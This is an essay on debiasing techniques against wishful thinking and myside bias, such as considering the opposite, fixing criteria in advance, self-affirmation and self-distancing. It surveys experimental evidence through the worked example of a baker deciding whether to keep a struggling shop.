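Together, these studies suggest that ability often makes people more accurate but does not reliably make them less one-sided. Suppose a baker reads good news correctly 55% of the time and bad news 45% of the time, and a bookkeeping course raises each figure by 20 percentage points. Out of 100 pieces of good news and 100 of bad, the baker's mistakes fall from 100 to 60, but the baker still misreads ten more pieces of bad news than good, as before.

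Careful thought is therefore most useful when there is something to work out, such as the profit on each loaf or the monthly cost of the loan. It is less reliable for weighing reasons. A baker who spends the week looking for reasons to borrow can become much surer that borrowing is right without learning anything new, as the debaters did after preparing their speeches.

What people think about may matter more than how long they think. Ballarini and Sloman made people consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Under those conditions, highly numerate people were more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. A baker who is good with figures could spend part of the week working out the best case against the loan as carefully as the case for it.

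## Methods that change how the evidence is questioned

Resolving to be objective about the loan gives the baker nothing specific to do. Psychologists have had more success with narrower instructions, which change what people ask about the evidence or make them decide in advance what it would have to show, while leaving their hopes and loyalties as they are.

### Imagining the opposite result

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the death penalty study to test whether instructions could remove the bias. They asked some participants to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially, as a judge or juror would. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the research the same way if it had found the opposite.

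Asking participants to be fair had no effect on the bias, but asking them about the opposite result removed it. Lord and colleagues found much the same in a second experiment, on how people test a first impression of someone's personality. The two experiments had only about 150 participants, but the first is encouraging for the baker because the people in it already had a view on capital punishment to defend.

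The baker can apply the same question to any piece of evidence:

1. Write down how someone gathered the evidence, leaving out what they found.
2. Imagine that they found the opposite.
3. Decide how much the evidence would count in that case, and list its faults.
4. Check whether the real evidence has the same faults.

Suppose a friend asks 20 customers whether they would keep buying bread if a loaf cost 30p more, and 16 say yes. The baker takes this as a reason to borrow. If 16 had said no, the baker would probably have objected that 20 people is a small sample, that the friend asked only on a Saturday, and that customers don't know what they will do until the price changes. All three objections also apply to the survey in which 16 said yes.

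This exposes a double standard but doesn't show which standard is right. In this case the harsher one is better, because 20 answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence either way. A good reason to expect survival may justify some extra doubt about bad news, as with the consultant, but the sample is just as small when the news is good.

### How many reasons to look for

A conscientious baker might go further and try to list every way the shop could fail. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that long lists can strengthen the belief they are meant to weaken. In one of their experiments, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most also read that one side had won, the British for some students and the Gurkhas for others. These students then estimated how likely they would have thought that result if they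 hadn't been told it. People usually overestimate this, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

| What the students did | Average estimate for the stated winner |
|---|---|
| Estimated one side's chances without learning the result | 48% |
| Learned the result and listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned the result and listed two ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Learned the result and tried to list ten ways | 68% |

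The students who tried to list ten ways managed fewer than nine on average and found it hard. They seem to have concluded from this difficulty that the war could hardly have ended differently. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation. People tried to list 12 ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. This increased their hindsight bias, except when they blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

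The war experiment is better evidence against long lists than for short ones, because the small drop from 58% to 54% could be due to chance. Each group had only about 20 students, and none of them had a stake in a war fought two centuries earlier.

It seems safer for a baker to look for two or three serious reasons why the shop could fail, and then investigate them, than to try for ten. A baker who gets stuck after five may feel reassured, even though any one of those five might be enough to close the shop, and hope could be making a sixth hard to think of.

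### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

In the lawsuit between the motorcyclist and the driver, people judged the case more fairly if they read it before learning which side they were on. Babcock and colleagues point out that this rarely helps in real life, since people in a collision know at once which side they are on. The baker likewise can't read the accounts without knowing whose shop it is. Babcock and colleagues therefore tested a method that people can use after taking a side.

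Ninety-eight business students negotiated the case in pairs, with points towards their course grade at stake. After reading the file, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. On average, the motorcyclist in these pairs predicted that the judge would award about $4,700 more than the driver predicted, compared with $21,800 more in the other pairs. One of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26.

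The list may not be the only reason for the improvement. The students also read that motorcyclists' estimates were typically $20,000 higher than drivers', according to the full instructions reprinted in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019). A student could have used that figure to adjust a prediction without thinking about any weakness. However, warnings about the bias had no effect in the earlier experiments.

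Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they thought was too suggestive and gave the task to 468 law students, each acting as a lawyer for one side. Among students who didn't list weaknesses, the motorcyclist's lawyers predicted awards about $8,200 higher than the driver's lawyers did. Listing weaknesses eliminated this gap, but the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement stayed about $16,000 apart. For the baker, this suggests that the method might improve a sales forecast without changing opinions about whether the sibling has behaved fairly.

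These students had only just learned which side they were on. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) instead studied 481 American lawyers working on real cases. Each lawyer chose a case due for trial within a year, named the minimum outcome they would count as a win, and estimated their chance of achieving it. Some of them, chosen at random, first had to think of reasons they might fail.

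Writing down the weaknesses of their cases made no difference to the lawyers' average confidence. Both groups put their chances of reaching their goal at 64.3% on average, and 57% of the lawyers reached it. The data rule out an average drop in confidence of more than about four percentage points. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people may resist the method when they are deeply invested in a real case. The lawyers may also have already known the weaknesses, and so learned nothing new by writing them down.

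This is probably the most relevant test for the baker, and its result is discouraging. But Stark and Milyavsky cite a 1985 study by Stephen Hoch that had a better result, also on people's own prospects. In it, considering the opposite made business students less overconfident about how many job offers they would get and when.

Eighteen of the lawyers would not give any reason, and only about 3% of the first reasons the others gave concerned the skill, experience or preparation of the lawyers on either side. The baker's list should therefore include personal failings, such as underpricing the bread or neglecting the accounts.

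The baker can also attach a probability to each reason, so that the list has to affect the forecast. Suppose the baker gives the shop an 80% chance of surviving, but thinks there is a 20% chance that a rent rise will close it, a 15% chance that losing the hotel's order will, and a 10% chance that the baker's bad back will. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all three is:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 61%

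Either the 80% is too high or at least one of the risks is overstated. The lawyers did not have to do this calculation, so their results don't show whether it would have helped them.

### Galef's self-tests

Julia Galef, a writer who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, collected several thought experiments of this kind in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). Each changes one feature of a situation that shouldn't affect the person's judgement, or at least not by much. If the judgement changes anyway, that feature may have been influencing it. (Another of Galef's tests, imagining oneself as an outsider, works mainly by reducing the emotional pull of the situation.)

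| Test | General question | The baker's version |
|---|---|---|
| Double standard | Would I judge someone else this way for the same behaviour? | If the café next door had lost money for five months, would I call it a slow start? |
| Selective sceptic | Would I find this evidence convincing if it supported the other side? | Would I trust this survey if it showed that customers would leave? |
| Conformity | Would I still believe this if the people around me stopped believing it? | If my relatives changed their minds about customers always paying for quality, would I? |
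| Status quo | If this weren't my present situation, would I choose it? | If I had the money I could get by closing, would I spend it on buying this shop? |

The selective sceptic test is nearly the same as the instruction in the death penalty experiment, so it has the best support of the four. Galef describes using it after finding fault with a study that contradicted her book's argument. She realised that she would have welcomed a study with the same faults if it had agreed with her.

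Failing a test doesn't prove that a belief is wrong. If the baker's relatives have kept shops for thirty years, their agreement is evidence about what customers will pay, so the baker would have some reason to reconsider if they changed their minds. The conformity test only shows how much the baker's belief depends on the relatives. For this baker, the test is also worth reversing by asking whether the forecast would seem less attractive if the sibling started to agree with it.

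The status quo test needs similar care, because changing course can lose money and be hard to reverse. Suppose the baker would have £25,000 left after selling the ovens and settling the lease. The test is then whether the shop would be worth buying for £25,000. What the baker originally spent is irrelevant, but reopening later would be difficult, so a baker who is unsure may reasonably keep the shop for a few more months.

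One weakness of all four tests is that the person being tested also judges the answers. A hopeful baker can sincerely reply, "Yes, I would have said the same about the café." A real example is harder to distort, so if the baker told friends last year that the café was finished after three bad months, that remark is a better guide to the baker's usual standard than anything they can imagine now.

### Criteria fixed in advance

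The baker can also decide, before knowing the results, what would count as failure. People who don't do this can adjust their standards later, as the psychologists Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2005. Participants chose between a man and a woman for jobs such as police chief, and tended to decide that the job required whichever strengths the man had. Participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidates' sex did not discriminate.

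The baker's criterion should state what to measure, over what period, what figure counts as failure and what will happen then. The baker can work out the figure from the shop's costs. Suppose rent, wages and other fixed costs come to £1,500 a week, and ingredients take 40p of every pound of sales. That leaves 60p of each pound to cover the fixed costs, so the shop needs sales of £2,500 a week to break even. In January the baker writes, "If weekly sales average less than £2,500 from April to June, I close."

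The length of the period matters because sales vary from week to week. Suppose the shop is viable, with true average sales of £2,650 a week and a standard deviation of £400. Sales in a single week would fall below £2,500 about 35% of the time, but a 13-week average would do so only about 9% of the time.

People find ways around their own criteria, sometimes without noticing. After the lawyers' cases had ended, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked them whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was. About 66% said they had, but only 57% actually had. A baker who keeps the criterion only in their head could misremember £2,500 as £2,200.

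| How the baker might evade the criterion | What to decide in January |
|---|---|
| Choosing a figure so low that the shop can't miss it | Calculate the figure from the costs |
| Counting a large wedding order in June | Say whether one-off orders count |
| Extending the deadline because of roadworks | List the exceptions, including lucky events that would make sales look too good |
| Not adding up the sales | Fix the day for doing it |

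Medical research shows the value of fixing criteria in advance and the temptation to abandon them. Before a trial starts, researchers now usually register the outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other changes may explain part of the drop, since later treatments had to improve on better existing care. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans, and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without properly disclosing it.

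A criterion can become outdated. If a housing development next to the shop is due to open in July, the baker has good reason to reconsider a June deadline. To check that this isn't an excuse, the baker can ask whether equally important bad news, such as the cancellation of a development they had been counting on, would have made them close before June.

### Rules for when to stop looking

The baker who stopped reading trade reports as soon as encouraging ones outnumbered discouraging ones had about a 75% chance of stopping within ten reports. If the baker had instead decided to read exactly ten and count them all, encouraging reports would have been in the majority only about 38% of the time. They would have been in the minority equally often, and tied the other 25% of the time.

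A stopping rule should also specify which reports to read, for example the ten most recent on independent bakeries. Otherwise the baker can meet the quota by choosing encouraging ones. The baker may also dismiss a discouraging report because it concerns a different sort of town, and read an eleventh to replace it. The objection may be valid, but the baker should raise it before seeing the report's conclusion and apply it to the encouraging reports as well.

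Reading a fixed number of documents can waste time if the answer becomes obvious early. The baker can therefore name in advance the findings that would end the search, as long as they include both good and bad ones. Either a landlord's written notice ending the lease or a five-year contract from the hotel would justify stopping after one document.

### Ranges in place of single figures

A single-number forecast can hide how uncertain it is. If the baker predicts sales of £2,700 a week, the shop seems safely above the £2,500 it needs. If the baker instead gives a range of £2,200 to £3,000, the forecast shows that the shop could easily lose money.

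To make such a range, the baker chooses a low figure that sales have a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that they have a 10% chance of exceeding. Sales should then fall inside the range about 80% of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people gave more realistic ranges when they treated the two ends as separate questions, probably because each question made them think of different evidence.

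People still tend to make their ranges much too narrow. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked the finance chiefs of American companies for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. The baker can check for this by recording each forecast range and the actual result. If only four of ten monthly results fall inside 80% ranges, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because someone whose ranges were accurate would do that badly less than 1% of the time. If most of the misses are on the low side, the forecasts are probably also too hopeful.

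Another method is to make a second estimate assuming the first is wrong, and average the two. A baker who first estimates £2,700 might consider why that could be wrong, arrive at £2,300, and use £2,500. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call*, tested this method alongside a warning about myside bias and an instruction to take the other side's perspective. The 166 participants acted as legal advisers, and those advising the claimant expected awards 69% higher than those advising the defendant did. The interventions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

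Thinking about bad outcomes may not change the forecast people act on. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite research by Ian Newby-Clark and others in which imagining pessimistic scenarios did not make people's predictions about their own lives less optimistic. The baker might write down £2,200 as the low end but still plan the loan repayments around £2,700. To prevent this, the baker can check whether the shop could make the repayments if sales were only £2,200.

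### Training people to recognise bias

All these methods depend on people remembering to use them, and training is supposed to make them habitual. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video that explained several biases and how to reduce them. The games reduced bias by at least 32% on tests taken immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by roughly 19% at both points. The games probably worked better because they gave people practice and feedback on how biased their answers had been.

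People might do better after debiasing training only because they know they are being tested for bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore studied whether training helped people who weren't expecting a test. Graduate business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective game about a missing neighbour. After each level, they learned how often they had looked only for evidence that would confirm their suspicions.

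In a separate class, with a different teacher and no mention of the game, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The past engine failures alone showed no clear connection with temperature, but comparing them with the races that had gone well showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

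Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The effect was not detectably weaker among students who had played it six or seven weeks earlier. According to the paper's abstract, trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but a fall from 72% to 59% is a reduction of about 19%.

The students had chosen when to play, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. To check this, Sellier and colleagues compared only those who played within three days before or after the case, and found an even larger difference (48% against 73%). Overall, most of the trained students still made the wrong choice, and the case was about an imaginary racing team.

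More recent research suggests that the training can also help experts. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session to 71 people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 118 students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, both on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. It also tested people only in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

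These experiments show that people can learn to look for evidence against a hypothesis, but none of them asked people about their own savings, families or careers. The baker may learn to do this just as well and still do it mainly for unwelcome conclusions, as the students in the card puzzle did.

### Warning people about their own bias

An easier approach is to remind people that they are biased just before they make a judgement. In *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, Marie, Altay and Strickland (2023) tested this on political issues that many Americans care about, including abortion and gun control. Participants were consistently more willing to share news stories that suited their side, especially on issues they considered absolutely important.

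In two of the experiments, with 889 and 740 people, the researchers personalised the warning by listing the issues each participant had called absolutely important and explaining that the participant was most likely to be biased on those. On a standardised scale, people's preference for stories that suited their own side was between 0.3 and 0.4, and the warning reduced it by about 0.08. The true effect could have been close to zero, and the warning did not work detectably better on the issues people cared about most.

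The researchers then tried a stronger version, in which they told people that sharing false stories could damage their reputation and asked them to rate how well each story fitted their political goals before deciding whether to share it. People shared fewer stories of every kind. But in the larger of two experiments, with 965 people, their preference for stories that favoured their own side barely changed. Their willingness to share fell most for true, non-political stories.

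These experiments measured what people would share, not what they believed, and someone may knowingly share one-sided news because they want their side to win. Still, the results fit the failure of the warnings in the motorcyclist's lawsuit. A note above the till saying "beware of wishful thinking" might make the baker slightly more doubtful about everything, including the flour prices, but still about as inclined as before to favour the hopeful forecast for the shop over the gloomy one.

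## Methods that loosen the hold of feelings and loyalties

Asking better questions about the accounts won't help a baker who can't bear to open them, so some methods work on the feelings and loyalties themselves to make an unwelcome answer easier to face. Psychologists have run experiments on three of these methods: self-affirmation, reappraisal and self-distancing. Most advice on facing an avoided question or loosening a loyalty comes instead from people who have found it useful themselves.

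### Noticing the urge to look away

People often avoid a subject without deciding to, so they need a way to notice when they are doing it. In *Staring into the abyss as a core life skill*, Ben Kuhn recommends deliberately asking yourself uncomfortable questions, such as what you would do if you had to leave your job today, and what the best argument is for doing that now. *More ways to spot abysses* adds other questions, such as what would be hard to acknowledge if it were true, and reports that they worked fairly well.

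The baker could answer a few of these in writing and watch for the ones they want to skip. Suppose the baker writes half a page about the flour supplier but puts off "What would you do if the shop closed?" to clean the oven. That reluctance shows where the baker has probably not looked properly. It doesn't show that the shop is failing, because the baker may have learned to flinch from the whole subject, including any good news.

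Kuhn also warns against asking too often whether to leave. Jobs and marriages go better when people commit to them, and someone who reconsiders theirs every week will put less into it. Kuhn suggests setting aside a day or two to weigh the decision seriously and take advice, then either leaving or not thinking about leaving again until there is a good deal of new information. A baker who has agreed to judge the shop on its sales from April to June can wait until the end of June to reconsider.

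Kuhn also suggests talking to someone, because people who think about a painful subject alone tend to repeat the same thoughts. The right person asks awkward questions and is pleasant to talk to. The sibling would probably ask the questions but be unpleasant to talk to.

Kuhn's evidence comes mostly from the career of Drew, Wave's chief executive. Drew and a co-founder built about ten mobile apps and dropped each one when it failed to catch on. They then succeeded with money transfers to Kenya, handed that business over to their staff, and started a new payments business that pulled out of three countries before it succeeded in Senegal. Kuhn estimates that Drew spent about five years on projects the company later abandoned, and thinks it would have lost far more by sticking with them.

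This story covers only one company, and Kuhn was looking at people whose work had turned out well. Founders who dropped a product a month before it would have taken off may have faced the facts just as bravely, but people rarely write essays about them.

### Planning for the unwelcome answer before judging it

Once the baker has found the frightening question, Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* recommends planning what to do if the bad answer is true before working out how likely it is. The title comes from Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. The idea is that people give up a belief more easily when they know what they would do without it.

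Yudkowsky gives the example of someone whose employer is planning layoffs. Losing the job frightens them most while they refuse to think about it, and less once they have calculated how long their savings would last, looked at the job market and planned what to do. Yudkowsky argues that they can fairly judge the chance of being laid off only after doing this. The method relies on the hope that imagining a bad outcome takes less courage than asking whether it will happen.

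For the baker, the steps would be:

1. Write down the feared answer, for example "The shop has to close."
2. Treat it as settled, and put off every argument against it.
3. Plan in detail what would happen next, including the money, the work and the conversation with the sibling.
4. Go back to the evidence and estimate how likely it is.

The third step needs real figures. If the baker spends £2,000 a month on household expenses, the £25,000 left after selling the ovens and settling the lease would last just over a year. If finding a job took four months, £17,000 would be left. The baker might also write down "You were right about the rent" and find that saying it is unpleasant but takes about three seconds.

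The baker can also see from the figures how much money a delay would lose, which wasn't possible while avoiding the subject. If the shop is losing £1,500 a month, waiting six months to close would reduce the £25,000 to £16,000. The baker can close comfortably now but would have less money left with each month of waiting, which is a reason to settle the question soon.

Yudkowsky thinks the second step is the hardest, because people's first impulse is to list reasons why the frightening thing can't be true. They also tend to imagine an exaggerated version of their own reaction. For instance, some religious believers say that morality would be impossible without God, but Yudkowsky doubts that they would commit murder if they lost their faith. People usually come to terms with bad events better than they expect.

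A sceptical commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat*, a later discussion of the 2008 essay, objects that imagining a different world is no argument for believing in it. That is true, but the method doesn't rely on such an argument. Planning for closure should give the baker no new evidence about whether the shop will close. If the baker then feels that closure is more likely, merely because it is now easy to picture, the exercise has introduced a new error.

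Planning for only one answer could also bias the baker towards it. An exhausted baker with a detailed and rather attractive plan for closing, and no plan for staying open, may start to read the accounts more pessimistically. It seems sensible to plan for staying open too, including for another ten years of getting up at four.

Yudkowsky reports using the method but cites no test of it. Engelmann and colleagues' experiments give it some indirect support, since people misjudged patterns that signaled a possible electric shock. If a plan makes closing the shop less dreadful, it should weaken the wish to believe that the shop is safe. But larger losses did not clearly increase the bias in those experiments, so making a loss feel smaller may not reduce it much.

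### Learning to enjoy being wrong

Kuhn describes repeatedly flinching from a thought, watching Drew deal with it, and seeing that the company was better off. Over the years, many such thoughts became attractive to Kuhn instead of repellent.

A baker who avoids looking at the accounts may have learned to do so because avoiding them brings relief. The baker could try to reverse this by pairing the task with something pleasant, such as breakfast at a favourite café on the day set for the accounts. The breakfast should not depend on the result, because a treat only after good months would give the baker one more reason to hope for a profit. Rewarding every change of mind would also be a mistake, because the baker might start changing their mind for the sake of it, or announce small changes to avoid a large one.

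Kuhn's account doesn't include any measurement of whether people who enjoy being wrong make better forecasts. But learning to enjoy it takes little effort to try, and it makes the baker more likely to know last month's figures.

### Writing about what one values

Self-affirmation is a way to make bad news less threatening. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people want to see themselves as good and capable in general, and that any part of their lives can support that view. Someone who feels secure as a parent or a friend should therefore have less need to defend themselves when a fact reflects badly on their business or politics.

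The usual exercise takes a few minutes. *Using Values Affirmation to Reduce the Effects of Stereotype Threat* describes a version from a trial with people who had high blood pressure. Patients read a list of 11 values and skills and circle the two or three that matter most to them. They write a few sentences about why these are important and about times when they were. Finally, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "I care about these values". Patients in the comparison group circle the values that matter least to them and write about why someone else might hold them.

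The baker could write about a value just before opening the February accounts. According to the theory, it should be a value unrelated to the shop, such as friendship, because writing about courage in business might give the baker one more thing to defend.

The early results were encouraging. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) gave people evidence against their views on capital punishment, and those who had first affirmed a value found it more persuasive. In another of their experiments, supporters and opponents of abortion rights read a debate between two activists. People who had written about a value were much less biased towards the activist on their own side, according to a summary by David Sherman and Geoffrey Cohen quoted in *Review of studies says you can decrease motivated cognition through self-affirmation*. Everyone became more confident in their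 opinion, but the increase was smaller among those who had done the exercise. Sherman and Cohen (2002) reported that affirmation also made people more willing to accept threatening health information and change their behaviour.

Later work on politics has not supported the method. Eight research teams that had been hopeful about it combined the results of 11 experiments on conspiracy theories, hostility between parties, trust in news and beliefs about facts. The largest experiment had 3,799 participants. None of the results fitted the theory. The researchers looked especially at people the method should have helped, such as strong partisans and people reading something that contradicted their views. On scales from 0 to 1, the average extra effect on these people was 0.00, and the margin of error excluded anything larger than about 0.01.

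That average combines different outcomes, so it is less precise than it looks. The teams also applied the idea to new questions rather than repeating the original experiments exactly, and they acknowledged that they might have left out something the method needs, perhaps a strong enough threat. But the earlier political experiments were mostly small, and they found effects under differing conditions. One from 2007 compared affirmed people with people who had just described failing to live up to an important value, so some of the difference could have come from making the second group feel worse.

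The exercise can also backfire. *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (Sherman et al., 2009) lists earlier experiments in which the exercise made people less open-minded in a negotiation or led them to think less carefully about what they read. People who feel good about themselves may be less afraid of bad news, but they may also feel less need to check their opinions.

Even the successful experiments mostly measured whether people yielded to an opposing argument, not how well they judged it. Suppose the baker normally accepts five out of ten true pieces of bad news about the shop and one out of ten false ones. If the exercise raised these numbers to seven and three, the baker would accept four more of the twenty claims, two true and two false. A baker who likes writing about friendship can harmlessly do so before opening the accounts, but that is no reason to trust the forecast more.

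### Looking at the facts like a scientist

Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation in order to change how one feels about it. Eran Halperin and colleagues tested it on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts* (2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reappraisal Defuses Strong Emotional Responses to Israel-Palestine Conflict*, thirty-nine Jewish Israelis looked at pictures chosen to make them angry. Some learned to respond as scientists would, analytically and with detachment, while the others had no instructions. All of them then watched a four-minute presentation about rocket attacks from Gaza and the kidnapping of an Israeli soldier. Those with the training felt less angry with Palestinians, and supported conciliatory policies more and aggressive ones less.

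In a second experiment, 60 people took part in the week around the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership in September 2011. Half had the training, then received three text messages reminding them to use it. The trained group showed the same pattern a week later and again after five months, when an experimenter they didn't know contacted them.

An effect lasting five months after one session and three text messages is surprising, and the samples were small, so the result needed repeating. Hurtado-Parrado, Sierra-Puentes and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia*, tried the laboratory version with 108 students in the days before Colombia's 2016 referendum on peace with the FARC guerrillas.

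| Average score | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions (10 to 50) | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Support for conciliatory statements (1 to 6) | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Support for aggressive statements (1 to 6) | 3.36 | 3.42 |

The training clearly calmed people down, but its effect on their opinions was much less certain. Support for aggressive statements hardly differed between the groups, and the difference in support for conciliatory ones was statistically significant only because the researchers had chosen a one-sided test, which counts differences in only one direction. On an ethics committee's advice, they had sent home 31 people who reported traumatic experiences, such as witnessing a murder. The experiment therefore can't show whether the technique works for people the conflict has hurt directly, whose position is closer to that of someone who may lose their savings.

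None of these experiments tested whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Calmer people supported more conciliatory policies, which isn't evidence that they were thinking better, though readers who favour such policies may see it that way. A ceasefire can be a good or a bad idea, and anger can be an accurate response to a kidnapping. The same limitation applies to *Emotion Regulation and the Cultivation of Political Tolerance*, in which Halperin, Pliskin and colleagues linked reappraisal to greater tolerance of people's least-liked political group.

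Filip Kiil's *Motivated Political Reasoning* came closer to testing accuracy, using three surveys of 4,186 Danish voters. Kiil reasoned that if people reject awkward facts to avoid feeling bad, those who can tolerate bad feelings should reject fewer such facts. *New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people in the first survey were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim about immigration when it suited their politics. The gap was just as large among those who said they generally accepted unpleasant feelings.

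In an experiment within the second survey, half the participants listened to a recording that taught them to notice unpleasant sensations without struggling against them. Everyone then read true statements from the national statistics office that went against their views. The recording made people more accepting of their feelings, but no more likely to believe the statements. In the third survey, people who habitually used reappraisal were slightly less biased, although Kiil had predicted they would be more biased.

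The prediction makes sense because explaining away bad news is itself a kind of reappraisal. A baker who responds to a £200 loss by thinking "every new shop goes through this" has changed the meaning of the loss and feels better. Clifford's shipowner quieted his doubts about the ship in the same way, and so let it sail. Calming thoughts help the baker's judgement only if they leave the facts alone. "This is a number, and I can read it" does that, but "this number doesn't really count" is a claim about the accounts and needs evidence.

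Kiil's results make it less likely that tolerating discomfort will cure bias by itself, at least on political facts. They may not fully apply to the baker, since a Danish voter risks very little by believing an unwelcome statistic. Being calm may help the baker mainly by making it easier to open the file, a step Kiil's respondents didn't face because the survey put the statements on the screen.

### Advice for a friend

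According to the Bible, King Solomon gave others wise advice but managed his own affairs badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked whether this is common. They had 104 American students, all in relationships, imagine that either their own partner or a close friend's partner had confessed to cheating. The students then answered questions designed to measure "wise reasoning". Those who imagined the friend's trouble scored about one standard deviation higher, a large difference.

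In the next experiment, 120 students thought about the same situations in either the first or the third person. A student called Anna, thinking about her own trouble, would ask "Why am I feeling this way?" in the first person or "Why is Anna feeling this way?" in the third. Students who thought about themselves in the third person scored higher than those who used "I", and about as high as those thinking about a friend.

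A third experiment, with 469 adults who imagined that someone close had betrayed them, found the same benefit, but smaller. Adults aged 60 to 80 did no better on their own problems than adults aged 20 to 40, so experience doesn't seem to remove the difference.

Grossmann and Kross's evidence is weaker than their title, which says that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap between reasoning about oneself and about others. When they pooled the last two experiments, the remaining gap was 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from about −1 to 1.3, so the true gap could still be large. Those two experiments also lacked a group who thought about their own trouble however they liked. The comparison group was told to immerse themselves in it and say "I" and "me" as much as possible, which may have made them reason worse than usual.

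The baker could use the method like this:

1. Describe the shop's position in writing, using the baker's own name and "he" or "she" throughout.
2. Include the figures a stranger would need, such as sales, rent and the size of the loan.
3. Put it away for a day.
4. Read it as a letter from an acquaintance, and write back with advice.

An acquaintance is probably a better choice than a close friend. If Stroud and Keller are right that good friends think better of each other than the evidence justifies, the baker might write back with the same generous excuses. Distance also adds no facts, so if the letter leaves out the fall in rye sales, the adviser won't know about it.

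For political quarrels, SPARQtools, a collection of psychological exercises, similarly recommends writing about the conflict as a neutral third person would see it. According to the site, this works best for people who value tolerance when they are calm. The exercise can bring people back to standards they already hold, but presumably does little for someone who never held them.

### Whether wiser means more accurate

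The infidelities in these experiments were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the students were right. The "wise reasoning" score combined measures of four desirable things, and the baker could do well on all four and still make a bad forecast.

| What the questions measured | How the baker could score well | How the forecast could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | Wanting more information about the local trade | The baker collects only encouraging information |
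| Looking for a compromise | Offering to meet the sibling halfway | The evidence may support one side |
| Considering other people's views | Thinking about how the quarrel affects the sibling | The sibling may have misread the rent |
| Seeing several ways things could turn out | Listing six possible futures for the shop | The baker gives the wrong one a 90% chance |

Compromise can ease a disagreement whether or not it makes both people more accurate. Suppose the baker puts the shop's chances at 80%, the sibling puts them at 20%, and they settle on 50%. If the evidence justifies 50%, both estimates have improved. If it justifies 20%, the baker's error has fallen from 60 percentage points to 30, but the sibling's has risen from zero to 30.

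The questionnaire did include one item that asked people how sure they were of their answers. In the largest experiment, people who scored well on the other questions were, if anything, slightly more certain than everyone else, so Grossmann and Kross left the item out of that analysis. That was reasonable if they wanted a consistent scale, but an overconfident baker most needs to get better at judging how sure to be.

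In a later trial that did look at predictions, Igor Grossmann and other colleagues asked people to keep a diary about an important event each day for four weeks, some in the first person and some in the third. Those who wrote in the third person improved more in wise reasoning about their own conflicts. They also predicted more accurately how they would feel about someone close to them over the following month, partly because their negative feelings turned out milder and so closer to their rather rosy predictions. Milder feelings are welcome in a family, but a bakery's sales won't move closer to a forecast in the same way.

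The baker can still reasonably use self-distancing, because people who consider several outcomes and want more information are more likely to notice something they had missed. Self-distancing should help most with decisions about the quarrel, such as how to answer the sibling's latest message, since all the experiments concerned personal conflicts.

### Holding a side more loosely

Distance from one's feelings may not be enough when the baker's side in an argument has become part of the baker's identity. Graham (2009), in *Keep Your Identity Small*, argues that discussions of politics and religion go nowhere because people's views on them are part of their identity. A programmer who identifies with one programming language can be just as unreasonable about it, while almost nobody minds which side won a Bronze Age battle. The trouble therefore depends more on the person than on the topic.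 Graham names baking as a subject that people can discuss calmly, and most people can, but presumably not this baker.

Graham advises letting as few things as possible into one's identity, because "the more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you". A person can like something or hold a view about it without making it a label for themselves. Graham allows a possible exception for labels such as "scientist", because a scientist is committed to following the evidence rather than to any particular conclusion.

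A baker who identifies as an honest, open-minded person may find it harder to admit to having been dishonest or closed-minded. People who score highly on open-mindedness show as much myside bias as anyone else, so identifying as open-minded evidently doesn't prevent it.

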